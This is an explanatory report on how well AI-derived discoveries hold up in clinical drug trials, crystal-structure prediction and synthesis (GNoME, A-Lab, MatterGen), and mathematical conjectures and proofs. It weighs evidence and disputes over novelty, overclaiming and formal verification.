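A drug can pass phase I without doing anything for the disease, since many phase I trials enrol healthy volunteers. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains the pattern by distinguishing the molecule from its target. Safety and absorption are properties of the molecule, which AI may well be good at designing. But efficacy depends on whether the target matters in the disease, so even a molecule that blocks its target perfectly will fail if the target is the wrong one.

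Even the phase I advantage may not come from better molecules. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI-derived programmes concern established biology and familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Roland's breakdown is consistent with this objection: the largest share of programmes used AI to design a molecule against a known target. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare AI-designed and conventional drugs that act on the same targets.

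Still, a real improvement in phase I success would be valuable. If phase II success stayed at 40%, raising phase I success from 50% to 80% would increase the share of drugs that pass both phases from 20% to 32%.

BenevolentAI's software proposed the target for BEN-2293, an eczema drug tested in a 28-day phase IIa trial of 91 adults. IntuitionLabs reports that the drug met its safety goal but missed both of its efficacy goals, for itch and for inflammation. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, counts Verge Genomics' VRG50635, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, among the field's high-profile setbacks. A blood marker that should have fallen in patients who took VRG50635 rose instead.

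A drug's failure does not always mean that the hypothesis behind it was wrong. DSP-1181, widely regarded as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, began phase I in January 2020, and its developer dropped it two years later. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that the drug's safety profile had been favourable, and that companies also abandon drugs for commercial reasons.

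### What counts as AI-discovered

As of November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed with AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Takeda, which beat Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu in a head-to-head trial (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). The FDA is reviewing it and should decide by mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, 2026, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*).

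People dispute whether zasocitinib belongs in the category, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Zasocitinib blocks the same enzyme as Sotyktu, TYK2, and doctors already knew that blocking it helps people with psoriasis. Approval would therefore be good evidence that these methods can produce an excellent molecule, but almost no evidence that AI can find the right target.

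No regulator defines "AI-discovered". The count by Jayatunga and colleagues included molecules that AI had designed, compounds aimed at targets that AI had identified, vaccines, and repurposed drugs. A company can use the label if AI contributed in any of these ways, and has a commercial reason to do so when investors want AI drugs. The pooled success rate therefore doesn't describe any particular use of AI.

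### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a more demanding test because AI contributed both the target and the molecule. Insilico Medicine used its software to predict that blocking an enzyme called TNIK would treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs, and then to help design a drug that blocks TNIK.

The phase IIa trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. It was designed mainly to test safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. IntuitionLabs reports that this rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group taking the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. Any rise is encouraging because lung capacity normally declines in this disease.

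The trial had so few patients that the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the high-dose group runs from 10.9 to 185.9 mL. If results in the placebo group were about as variable, the interval for the difference between the groups would run from slightly below zero to about 240 mL. Only 67% of the high-dose group finished treatment, compared with 88% on placebo. Across the trial, seven patients stopped because of liver problems. Four of the seven were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease, so rentosertib may not have been the only cause.

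In July 2026 Insilico registered a phase III trial with about 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment. A year is long enough to see whether the improvement lasts, and a larger trial will show more clearly how often the drug harms the liver. It will also be one of the first large tests of a target that AI proposed.

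## How many predicted materials are real and new?

To count as a discovery, a predicted crystal only has to exist and differ from known crystals. Chemists have argued since 2023 over whether laboratories really made some of the best-known AI-predicted materials, and whether any of them were new. The dispute has arisen even though existence and novelty sound far easier to check than whether a drug helps patients. Much of the confusion comes from treating a computed energy as a laboratory result.

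### Energy above the hull

Before making a crystal, chemists usually estimate whether it would break down into something else. They calculate its energy with density functional theory, a standard approximation to quantum mechanics, and compare it with the energies of other crystals made from the same elements.

Suppose elements A and B form one known compound, AB, whose energy is 400 meV per atom below that of the separate elements (a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt). On a graph of energy against composition, A and B are at 0 on the left and right edges, and AB is midway across, at −400. The lines from A to AB and from AB to B form the convex hull, which gives the lowest energy that any mixture of known crystals can reach at each composition.

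Now a model proposes A₃B. At that composition the hull is at −200 meV, the energy of a mixture of A and AB. If A₃B is at −150 meV, it lies 50 meV above the hull and would release energy by breaking down into A and AB. If it is at −230 meV, it lies 30 meV below the old hull, so it counts as stable and becomes a new corner of the hull.

A candidate can therefore look stable only because a better competitor is missing from the database. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, compared three large open databases on 34 compounds they planned to make. Of the 31 compounds listed in at least two databases, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. For two compounds, the databases differed by about 100 meV per atom, so at least one value for each must be wrong.

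### Stable, unique and new

Developers of generative models for crystals usually report the share of their output that is stable, unique and new. "Stable" means on the hull or within a chosen distance of it, "unique" means not a repeat of another structure in the batch, and "new" means absent from a reference database. If 60 of 100 generated structures are stable, 10 of those 60 are repeats, and 12 of the remaining 50 are in the database, the score is 38%.

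MatterGen, a Microsoft model, has about that score. It starts with a random arrangement of atoms and gradually refines the elements, their positions and the shape of the repeating block. Microsoft gives the figure as 38.57%, which corresponds to 395 of 1,024 structures. Zeni, Pinsler and Zügner (2023) reported in *MatterGen* that its structures were more than twice as likely to be new and stable as those of earlier models. The gain came partly from a better design and partly from more and better training data, totaling 608,000 stable materials, according to Microsoft's *MatterGen* page.

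*Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (2025) compared four generative models, including MatterGen, with older, simpler methods such as swapping elements in known crystals. The older methods proposed stable materials more often. The generative models proposed more unfamiliar structures and were better at matching a target electronic property. Neither approach was good at finding materials exceptionally resistant to compression. Screening the output with another machine-learning model improved the results of both.

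These scores come entirely from computers, and a score of 38% doesn't mean that a chemist could make 38 of every 100 structures.

### Why a stable crystal may not form

The usual hull describes crystals at absolute zero, while chemists often make them at around 1,000 °C. A different crystal may be more stable at that temperature, or the ingredients may first form some other compound and stop reacting. The hull can also make a real material look unlikely. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, note that the Materials Project, one of the open databases, lists 21 forms of silica within 10 meV of the hull. Cristobalite, which they call the second most common form, is not among them.

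A known material can also look new if its elements share positions in the crystal. For example, sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form a single disordered crystal, in which sodium and potassium atoms occupy the same set of positions at random. The standard calculations need a definite element at every position, so databases of computed crystals contain only ordered versions, in which each element has its own positions. Software can easily misclassify an ordered version as a new compound when chemists have been making the disordered one for decades. About half the entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main collection of crystals that chemists have reported, involve some disorder.

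Higher temperatures favour disorder. If two elements share a set of sites equally and at random, their disorder lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per site, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C that is about 76 meV per site, or 38 meV per atom if half the atoms are on shared sites. Random mixing usually raises the energy, but if the increase is smaller than this reduction, the predicted ordered crystal won't form at that temperature.

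X-ray diffraction can often show which version a laboratory has made, because ordering adds lines to the diffraction pattern. The method fails when the two elements have similar numbers of electrons. In two of the compounds that Di Gianluca's team made, the lines from ordered iron and cobalt would have been at most 0.04% as intense as the strongest line, too faint to detect.

### GNoME's 380,000 stable crystals

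In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had discovered 2.2 million new crystals, of which 380,000 were stable (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*). GNoME generated candidate structures, used a neural network to discard the unpromising ones, and checked the rest with density functional theory. All 2.2 million were stable compared with the crystals already in the Materials Project, but only about 380,000 were still stable when the researchers also compared the new crystals with one another.

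Aykol (2024), in slides for Google DeepMind, reports that other scientists had independently made 736 of GNoME's predicted structures, which shows that GNoME can predict real crystals. That is about one in 500 of the structures judged stable, but it isn't a success rate, because chemists have never tried to make most of the others. The 736 are probably also easier to make than average, since chemists had made them without GNoME's help.

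In the best-known critique, *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) searched part of the database for compounds that were credible, new and useful, and found scant evidence of any that were all three. According to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, they had yet to find any "strikingly novel compounds" there. The Stack quotes their objection that a large fraction of the 384,870 compositions adopt structures already in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database. They also argued that Google DeepMind should have called its predictions compounds rather than materials, because a compound becomes a material only when it has some potential use.

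The point about known structures is weaker than it sounds, because many different compounds have the same structure as table salt, and each was new when somebody first made it. A familiar structure makes a prediction less surprising and perhaps more likely to be right. The objection to the wording is stronger. GNoME's predictions were based on calculations, so they were not confabulated, but saying that Google DeepMind had "discovered" the crystals presented a hypothesis as a finding.

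Some chemists have found the predictions useful. Aykol's slides cite Miura and colleagues, who used GNoME to help make new chlorides containing four elements.

### A-Lab's disputed successes

A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, was built to make predicted compounds with little human help. Robots mix powders, heat them, and measure the products with X-rays. Software then identifies what formed and, if necessary, chooses another recipe.

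*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports, for example, that most of A-Lab's recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉ first produced two other compounds. Reacting further would have released only 8 meV per atom, so these compounds remained. The software detected that one set of ingredients behaved differently and tested it at higher temperatures. That set formed another intermediate, which could release 77 meV per atom by reacting further, and at 1,000 °C the product was 75% CaFe₂P₂O₉. A-Lab stopped there because it counted any yield above 50% as a success.

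The original abstract of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported that the laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the compounds were new. They found at least one problem with 35 of the 36 compounds that A-Lab had classed as full successes, and several problems with many of them.

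| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the predicted ordering, although chemists already knew a disordered version | 24 |
| Proposed structure fitted the X-ray data very badly | 18 |
| Structure used in the analysis differed from the one predicted | 8 |
| Correctly identified, but already reported | 3 |

For example, the predicted ordered form of Mg₃NiO₄ should produce an extra X-ray diffraction line at about 21 degrees. A-Lab's sample had no such line, and its unit-cell dimensions matched an ordinary mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for many years. Five other products were probably disordered lead antimony oxides that chemists had already reported in the 1980s.

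CaFe₂P₂O₉ was the only compound without a listed problem. Geologists described it as a new mineral in 2023, after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper, so it may have been a real prediction of an unknown compound, although others published it first.

Leeman and colleagues had to trace the X-ray data from published figures, and they don't claim their own fits are definitive. Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the A-Lab project, had replied to an early version of the criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he posted more data to support the results. He accepted that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

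In *Author Correction* (*Nature*, 2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the X-ray data by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and classed the other four as inconclusive. They also removed a compound that the training data had included by mistake. The count of confirmed successes is now 36 of 57, and the original paper's title no longer includes the word "novel".

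In the correction, the team concedes most of the argument about novelty. Its table now lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compounds for nearly all the targets, with a few exceptions such as CaNi(PO₃)₄ and KBaPrWO₆. The argument about identification is less settled, because the two sides define success differently. Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that the figure of 36 includes partly disordered versions of the targets. In those cases, A-Lab may well have made something close to the target, but it did not confirm that it had made the ordered crystal predicted in the database.

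A-Lab's trouble was with interpreting results, not with its robots. Over 18 months and 2,455 samples, operations ran into errors only about 3.9% of the time. Unless the analysis also improves, a faster laboratory will only produce doubtful identifications more quickly.

### The compound made to demonstrate MatterGen

The final MatterGen paper, published in *Nature* in January 2025, included a laboratory test. The developers used the model to generate a material with a target bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. The model generated TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. Collaborators in Shenzhen made a disordered version with a bulk modulus of 169 gigapascals, about 15% below the target.

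*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) argues that chemists had known the compound since 1971. An oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium has the same disordered structure. The match is easy to miss because the two published descriptions orient the structure 90 degrees apart. When one is rotated to line up with the other, the atoms are in the same places to within measurement error. The older structure was in the database Microsoft used to check for novelty, but the check missed it.

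Juelsholt also refitted the X-ray data. The original analysis had assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible. With more realistic assumptions, tantalum made up about 43% of the metal atoms, closer to the 50% in the known oxide than to the 33% MatterGen had proposed. The known oxide also meets the design goal better, with a bulk modulus of 181 gigapascals.

Juelsholt acknowledges that nobody had reported the exact composition MatterGen proposed, but argues that tantalum and chromium can mix over a wide range of proportions, so anyone could name endless "new" compositions in between. That seems right unless a composition has unusually good properties, and this one did not. The case shows that the novelty check can fail, but not how often. Among MatterGen's other public predictions, Juelsholt found no more that matched known compounds, apart from some iron-based oxides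 that Zeni and colleagues had themselves flagged as probably disordered.

### Better filters and stricter tests

One way to improve on the hull is to learn from what chemists have made. Prein and colleagues trained a model on 49,318 compositions that the Materials Project lists as made and 129,306 that it lists as theoretical. In a test on other compositions, 76% of those the model judged makeable were listed as made, compared with 53% of those within 50 meV of the hull. Both methods found about 80% of the test compositions listed as made. Some of the apparent errors may be compounds that nobody has tried to make.

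They then applied the model to 4.4 million computed structures, including GNoME's, and it classified 1.3 million as makeable. The researchers narrowed these to about 500 using stricter thresholds and practical limits, such as excluding toxic compounds, and chose 24 to make. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles and couldn't be examined. Of the other 16, 7 matched their targets, which is 44% of the samples examined and 29% of those started. In an earlier attempt with a model that considered only composition, they made none of nine targets.

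Di Gianluca and colleagues describe six of the seven as already reported. The seventh appears to be a new form of Y₂MnFeO₆, but it made up only 3.3% of its sample, far below A-Lab's 50% standard. One of the six, a GNoME prediction called Nd₃BTeO₉, formed almost pure. Another group had already made it, although Prein and colleagues could find no structure file for it. The model seems to be good at identifying compounds that chemists can make, partly because chemists have often made them or something very similar.

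Di Gianluca and colleagues were stricter with their 34 compounds, counting a prediction as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. They melted the elements together with an electric arc, heated some of the samples for another week, and compared the X-ray patterns with both ordered and disordered structures.

Eight of the 34 formed the predicted structure or another ordered structure with the same composition. Ten formed a disordered version, and most of the rest separated into other compounds. Three of the eight were already known, although the team had screened for known materials. One of these was in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, but the Materials Project had marked it as theoretical.

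Three compounds, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were entirely new. That is about 9% of the 34, with a 95% interval from roughly 3% to 23%. The team also found the first known structure for YCoSi₃, a composition chemists had listed in 1974, and an ordered version of a known type of compound at a new composition.

Three filters together would have narrowed the 34 compounds to 11, including all eight that formed. The filters require a predicted chance of disorder below 20%, an energy below the hull in one particular database, and a calculation showing that small vibrations would not make the crystal collapse into another shape. But the researchers chose this combination after seeing the results, so it will probably do worse on other compounds.

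Success also depends on the chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a study by Gautier's group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all previously unreported and all from one well-understood family. The group's purest products were at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, about five times the typical margin of the eight compounds that formed in the newer test. Another group tried to make 15 predicted sulfides and selenides but made none.

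### Computed, made, new and useful

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that studies of new materials state whether they report a design, a material somebody has made, a measured property or a confirmed claim. "Discovered" can mean any of these, and the count differs greatly depending on which is meant.

| Claim | Best available count | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Computed as stable | 380,000 from GNoME | The hull ignores heat and may lack competitors |
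| Made | 736 of GNoME's structures | Other scientists made them independently, and most of the rest are untested |
| New | 3 of the 34 that Di Gianluca and colleagues tried | The sample is small, and the compounds come from other databases |
| Useful | None shown by GNoME, A-Lab or MatterGen | Few tests have measured a useful property |

The review *From prediction to realization* similarly reports that millions of structures had been predicted to be stable, but only several hundred had been made by the time of publication. MatterGen's oxide comes closest to demonstrating usefulness, since MatterGen's developers measured the property they had asked for, but a known oxide performs better.

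Even a 9% success rate would yield about 34,000 real, new compounds from GNoME's 380,000 stable predictions. That rate may not hold for the full list, because Di Gianluca's team chose compounds suited to arc melting. Trying to make every compound on the list would take about 310 years at A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days. Of the 11 compounds that passed the three filters, 3 were new, compared with none of the 23 that failed. A filter that worked this well on other compounds would avoid about two thirds of the experiments.

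## How do AI-generated conjectures in mathematics hold up?

A correct proof or counterexample settles a mathematical conjecture for good, whereas chemists can argue for years over whether a powder contains the crystal a computer predicted. Programs have proposed conjectures since the 1980s. Many turned out to be true, though some were false and others were already known. AI systems have recently become very good at settling conjectures too, but people proposed the famous ones they have settled.

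### Evidence before a proof

A conjecture can agree with every computed case, survive searches for counterexamples, and fit with proven results. In the 1790s the teenage Carl Friedrich Gauss studied tables of prime numbers and guessed that about x/ln x of the numbers up to x are prime. Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, notes that the proof had to wait until 1896 because it needed methods that did not yet exist.

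Other patterns hold for a great many cases and still fail. In 2015 the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun studied ways of writing a whole number as the number of primes up to k(k + 1) plus the number of primes up to m(m + 1)/2, where k and m are positive whole numbers. For example, 10 can be written in three ways, as 1 + 9, 8 + 2 and 10 + 0. The first uses k = 1 and m = 7, since there is 1 prime up to 2 and there are 9 up to 28. Sun conjectured that 1, 4 and 6 are the only numbers that can be written in exactly one way.

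The conjecture fails at 51,156, which can be written in the required form in only one way, as 58 + 51,098. These are the numbers of primes up to 272 (k = 16) and up to 626,640 (m = 1,119). Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, reports that an AI model found this counterexample and proved it. Larger numbers generally have more ways, with an average of about 14 near 51,000, so the conjecture looks safer the further one checks. If the number of ways varied at random around 14, only about one number in 100,000 would have a single way, but the conjecture has to hold for every number.

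A failed search for a counterexample is evidence only about the cases and methods people tried. One counterexample in *OEIS Open* is case number 162,178,349,052,694 of a conjecture, which a computer checking a million cases a second would need about five years to reach. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. It used methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in the problem did not normally use.

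Formulas for constants such as π have a different kind of numerical support, the number of digits they match. If a program tries a billion formulas and accepts any whose value matches to nine digits, about one will match by accident. If it requires 50 digits, the expected number of accidental matches falls to 10⁻⁴¹. That practically rules out coincidence, but a formula can still be false, because there can be a mathematical reason why its value is extremely close to the constant without being equal to it.

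For example, the integral of sin(x)/x from zero to infinity is π/2. It remains exactly π/2 when sin(x)/x is multiplied by sin(x/3)/(x/3), and then by the matching factors for 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13. The factor for 15 lowers it by about 0.00000000002, so a check to ten decimal places would miss it. Theory is a better guide here than numerical checks, because the pattern holds as long as the sum 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 and so on is no more than 1, and adding 1/15 raises that sum from 0.96 to 1.02.

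### Graffiti and the flood of conjectures

Graffiti, a program that the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote in the 1980s, proposes inequalities about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. According to *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* (2023), it tests each inequality on a database of known graphs and proposes it if none is a counterexample.

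One conjecture from the computer program Graffiti was that a graph's independence number, the size of the largest set of points with no lines between them, is never smaller than its residue. The residue is calculated from the number of lines at each point, listed from largest to smallest. The first number, d, is deleted, 1 is subtracted from each of the next d numbers, and the list is sorted again. This is repeated until only zeros remain, and the residue is the number of zeros. For four points in a chain, the list 2, 2, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0 and then 0, 0, so the residue is 2, which equals the independence number. *Conjecture of TxGraffiti* (2021) credits Favaron, Mahéo and Saclé with proving the inequality for all graphs.

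Most inequalities that hold for every graph in the database are useless, because they are obvious or weaker than one already on the list. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning generated conjectures with TxGraffiti* (2024) calls their overproduction the "Sorcerer's Apprentice Problem". Fajtlowicz's remedy, the Dalmatian heuristic, keeps a new inequality only if it gives a tighter bound than all the others for at least one stored graph. Suppose the existing upper bounds for three graphs are 5, 7 and 9. The heuristic rejects an inequality that gives 6, 8 and 10 but keeps one that gives 6, 6 and 10, because it lowers the second bound from 7 to 6.

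There seems to be no complete count of how many of Graffiti's conjectures mathematicians have proved or refuted. *The Optimist* (2024) lists many of the papers the conjectures inspired. In one of these, from 1989, Noga Alon and Paul Seymour refuted the rank-colouring conjecture, that the number of colours needed to give joined points different colours never exceeds the rank of the graph's matrix. Their counterexample needs 32 colours, but its matrix has rank 29. Other conjectures took much longer to settle. *Three Graffiti.pc Conjectures on Largest Induced Trees* (2026) gives proofs of three from a successor program.

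Language models are again producing conjectures in large numbers. In *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026), 792 machine-generated conjectures included only about 420 different ones. LeanConjecturer, an earlier system, generated roughly 12,000 candidates and kept fewer than a third after discarding those that were invalid or too easy. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) adds AI referees instructed to reject any conjecture that is false, known, easy or a routine variation. AI judges are poor at recognising novelty, but in mathematics they can at least look for a counterexample or a short proof.

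### Formulas from the Ramanujan Machine

The Ramanujan Machine, a project at the Technion in Israel, searches for formulas for mathematical constants. Many are continued fractions, in which each denominator contains another fraction. *Ramanujan in Computing Technology* (2021) gives this example:

e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − 4/(7 − …)))).

Stopping at 4, 5, 6 and 7 gives 2.75, 2.7222, 2.71875 and 2.71833, and the true value is 2.71828.

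The results table in *The Ramanujan Machine* (2019) marks several of the formulas as already known, including one that Roger Apéry used in the 1970s to prove that the constant ζ(3) is not a ratio of whole numbers. Mathematicians soon proved some of the others. *Proof and generalization of conjectures of Ramanujan Machine* (Yamamoto, 2024) proves 38. Thirty-one of these follow from a single general formula, so the number of conjectures proved is a poor measure of how many separate ideas the program found.

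The formulas have also guided further work. Hundreds of formulas for e led the team to a more general structure, which *Algorithm-assisted discovery of an intrinsic order among mathematical constants* (2023) calls a conservative matrix field. The team later found similar structures for π and other constants.

*The Ramanujan Challenge For AI* (2026) sets AI systems ten problems, eight with proofs that the team kept private at first and two that were open. The team says most of the formulas are complicated because AI can immediately prove most simple ones.

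### Neural networks that gave mathematicians hints

In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies and colleagues trained neural networks to predict one mathematical quantity from others and looked at which inputs mattered most. The mathematicians on the team then wrote the conjectures themselves.

In knot theory, researchers trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature, a whole number, from measurements of the space around the knot. One measurement, the slope, was especially informative. The researchers conjectured that the slope and twice the signature differ by less than a fixed multiple of the space's volume plus a constant. The conjecture held in several large datasets, but the researchers then built counterexamples from specially chosen braids. They later proved an inequality that includes another measurement, the injectivity radius.

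The other project concerned pairs of permutations. Each pair has a polynomial and a graph, and mathematicians had suspected for about 40 years that the graph alone determines the polynomial. By studying which parts of the graph the network relied on, the researchers found a formula that would prove this if it always worked. The formula worked for about three million graphs, but they had not proved it when they published it. Other mathematicians have since used the idea to prove the older conjecture in special cases.

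### The Birch test

In 2024, Yang-Hui He and Mikhail Burtsev named a test for AI-generated conjectures after the mathematician Bryan Birch. To pass, a conjecture must be automatic (the AI produced it without human steering), interpretable (people can state it precisely), and non-trivial enough for mathematicians to work on it. In the early 1960s, Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used a computer in Cambridge to plot data on elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation, and found one of the most famous conjectures in number theory.

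Yang-Hui He thinks no major conjecture has passed the test. The knot theory result fails on non-triviality because its discoverers proved it themselves. A pattern called murmurations, which He found with three colleagues, came closest. They took certain numbers that count an elliptic curve's solutions and averaged them over many curves, and the averages rose and fell in waves like a flock of starlings. Number theorists are still working on the pattern, but it fails the test because the researchers steered the search. *Murmurations* (2026) adds that Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer could have spotted the pattern in their own data.

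The non-triviality standard is a little odd because a conjecture counts for less if somebody proves it quickly. That made sense when a quick proof usually meant an easy problem. But as AI systems get better at proving theorems, even a deep conjecture might stay open for only a few days, and the standard would then measure the strength of the provers as much as the quality of the conjecture.

The automatic standard is also open to interpretation. *Mathematics* (2025) forbids people from choosing even the data, the literature or the algorithm, which would exclude nearly everything done so far. Several theorems and counterexamples from the summer of 2026 reportedly meet all three criteria, but they answered questions that people had asked. *MECA* (2026) observes that most AI systems for mathematics work on targets supplied by humans, benchmarks or existing texts.

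### Settling other people's conjectures

AlphaEvolve, which searches for programs that score well on a given problem, had made progress on 23 of 67 mathematical problems by September 2026. It usually produces an object rather than a general proof. In 11-dimensional space, for example, it found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one. This proves that 593 is possible but doesn't rule out 594. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) points out that such searches aim to construct objects, not to choose worthwhile problems.

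*OEIS Open* is more informative about success rates because it also reports failures. Adamczewski asked AI models to prove or disprove 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 (30%) with a limit of $50 per conjecture, at an average cost of about $10 per success. Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of a random sample of 100 with a limit of $200. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers did not improve the results of the models tested with it.

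### The exponent that was supposed to be 2

The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices, or square tables of numbers, takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81 operations. Researchers have since looked for the smallest possible exponent, which cannot be below 2 because the answer contains n² numbers. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts that the best known exponent had fallen to about 2.371 by 2024, and that many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

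In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable over the complex numbers. On 24 November it released another proving that no lower exponent is possible. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n^2.25 is ten times n², and the ratio grows with matrix size.

The experts' expectation that the matrix multiplication exponent is 2 had less evidence behind it than their agreement suggested. Nobody had proved that the exponent must be above 2, and the best known upper bound had been falling for decades. But both facts would be expected whether the true value was 2 or 2.25, so they hardly helped to decide between the two. Opinions on the matter came down to "a sense of how the world should be", according to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021). Because the experts shared the same few facts and the same taste for a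 neat answer, their agreement provided little more evidence than one expert's opinion would have.

Expert opinion can still be useful. One famous surprise cannot show how often experts are wrong, and neither can *Nature*'s rejection of Karikó and Weissman's paper. To find out, someone would have to record the probabilities experts assign to many conjectures and compare them with later proofs and counterexamples.

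### What Lean certifies

Lean's kernel, the core of the software, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so a final check has to confirm that no such gaps or extra axioms remain. If a proof passes, the formal statement is true. Lean cannot check whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant.

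One of the conjectures settled in *OEIS Open* was formalized incorrectly. Neil Sloane, the founder of the OEIS, had conjectured that one of its sequences was the same as a sequence in a figure by another author. The formal version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the AI model proved only that the first sequence equals itself. The proof cost about $3, and the benchmark counted the conjecture as proved.

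Such errors are common enough to need continual checking. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of more than 7,500 formal statements. Contributors have corrected 291 of them because they did not match the intended meaning. Sometimes the original problem was itself incomplete. An attempt to formalise Erdős problem 978 showed that it needed several conditions that nobody had written down. The formal version of problem 124 had an extra condition that might have made it easier, but the proof found by the AI system Aristotle happened not to use it.

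It helps if someone else writes the formal statement before there is a proof, because the prover then can't adjust it to suit the result. OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, used the collection's existing statement with only technical changes. People still have to compare the formal and written versions of a theorem. For the matrix result, Maier found that the formal version covers methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the written theorem also allows division. This makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions over infinite fields.

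A proof is easy to check only after somebody has written it in Lean. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, many without formal proofs. The papers reportedly ranged from work worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, to claims that were wrong. OpenAI withdrew three of the unformalised papers after a sign error was found.

### Old solutions announced as new

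In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. He deleted the post after Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, called it a misrepresentation. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in earlier papers.

The search was useful because it found papers that even the list's maintainer had missed. The claim of discovery was the confabulation, since its only basis was a label on a website. A proof checker would not have caught the mistake because the solutions were correct, so somebody had to read the references.

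Records of AI work on these problems now distinguish apparently new results from literature searches. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that, depending on the counting method, a community list up to June 2026 contained 57 or 61 contributions by AI systems with little human help and 77 or 84 literature searches. Nobody had identified comparable earlier work for the first group, but the 2025 episode showed that such work may still exist.

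### Interest, depth and credit

When a computer can check whether a result is true, mathematicians still have to decide whether it was worth proving. For 47% of the conjectures in *OEIS Open*, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence listed no links or references, and most had probably received little attention. Epoch AI asked specialists to grade a set of open problems before anyone solved them, which prevents a solution from making a problem look more important. By autumn 2026, AI systems, alone or with human help, had solved 10 of the 49:

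| Grade given in advance | Solved | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 | 22 |
| Solid result | 2 | 18 |
| Major advance | 1 | 6 |
| Breakthrough | 1 | 3 |

People can overlook an important result in an AI-generated proof. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 9/4 paper contained a second result, about how much computation it takes to check whether all the items in a list are different. It was the first proof of its kind that the computation must grow faster than the length of the list, and it answered a question from the 1970s. OpenAI had not noticed this result, and two outside mathematicians pointed it out after reading the proof.

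A proof's depth often becomes clear only when people rework it. Will Sawin found a better argument for the counterexample to Erdős's 1946 conjecture. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains OpenAI's result and gives an explicit algorithm. Several other mathematicians re-proved or extended the October result within two months. Such work helps show which ideas in a proof are essential and where else they might apply.

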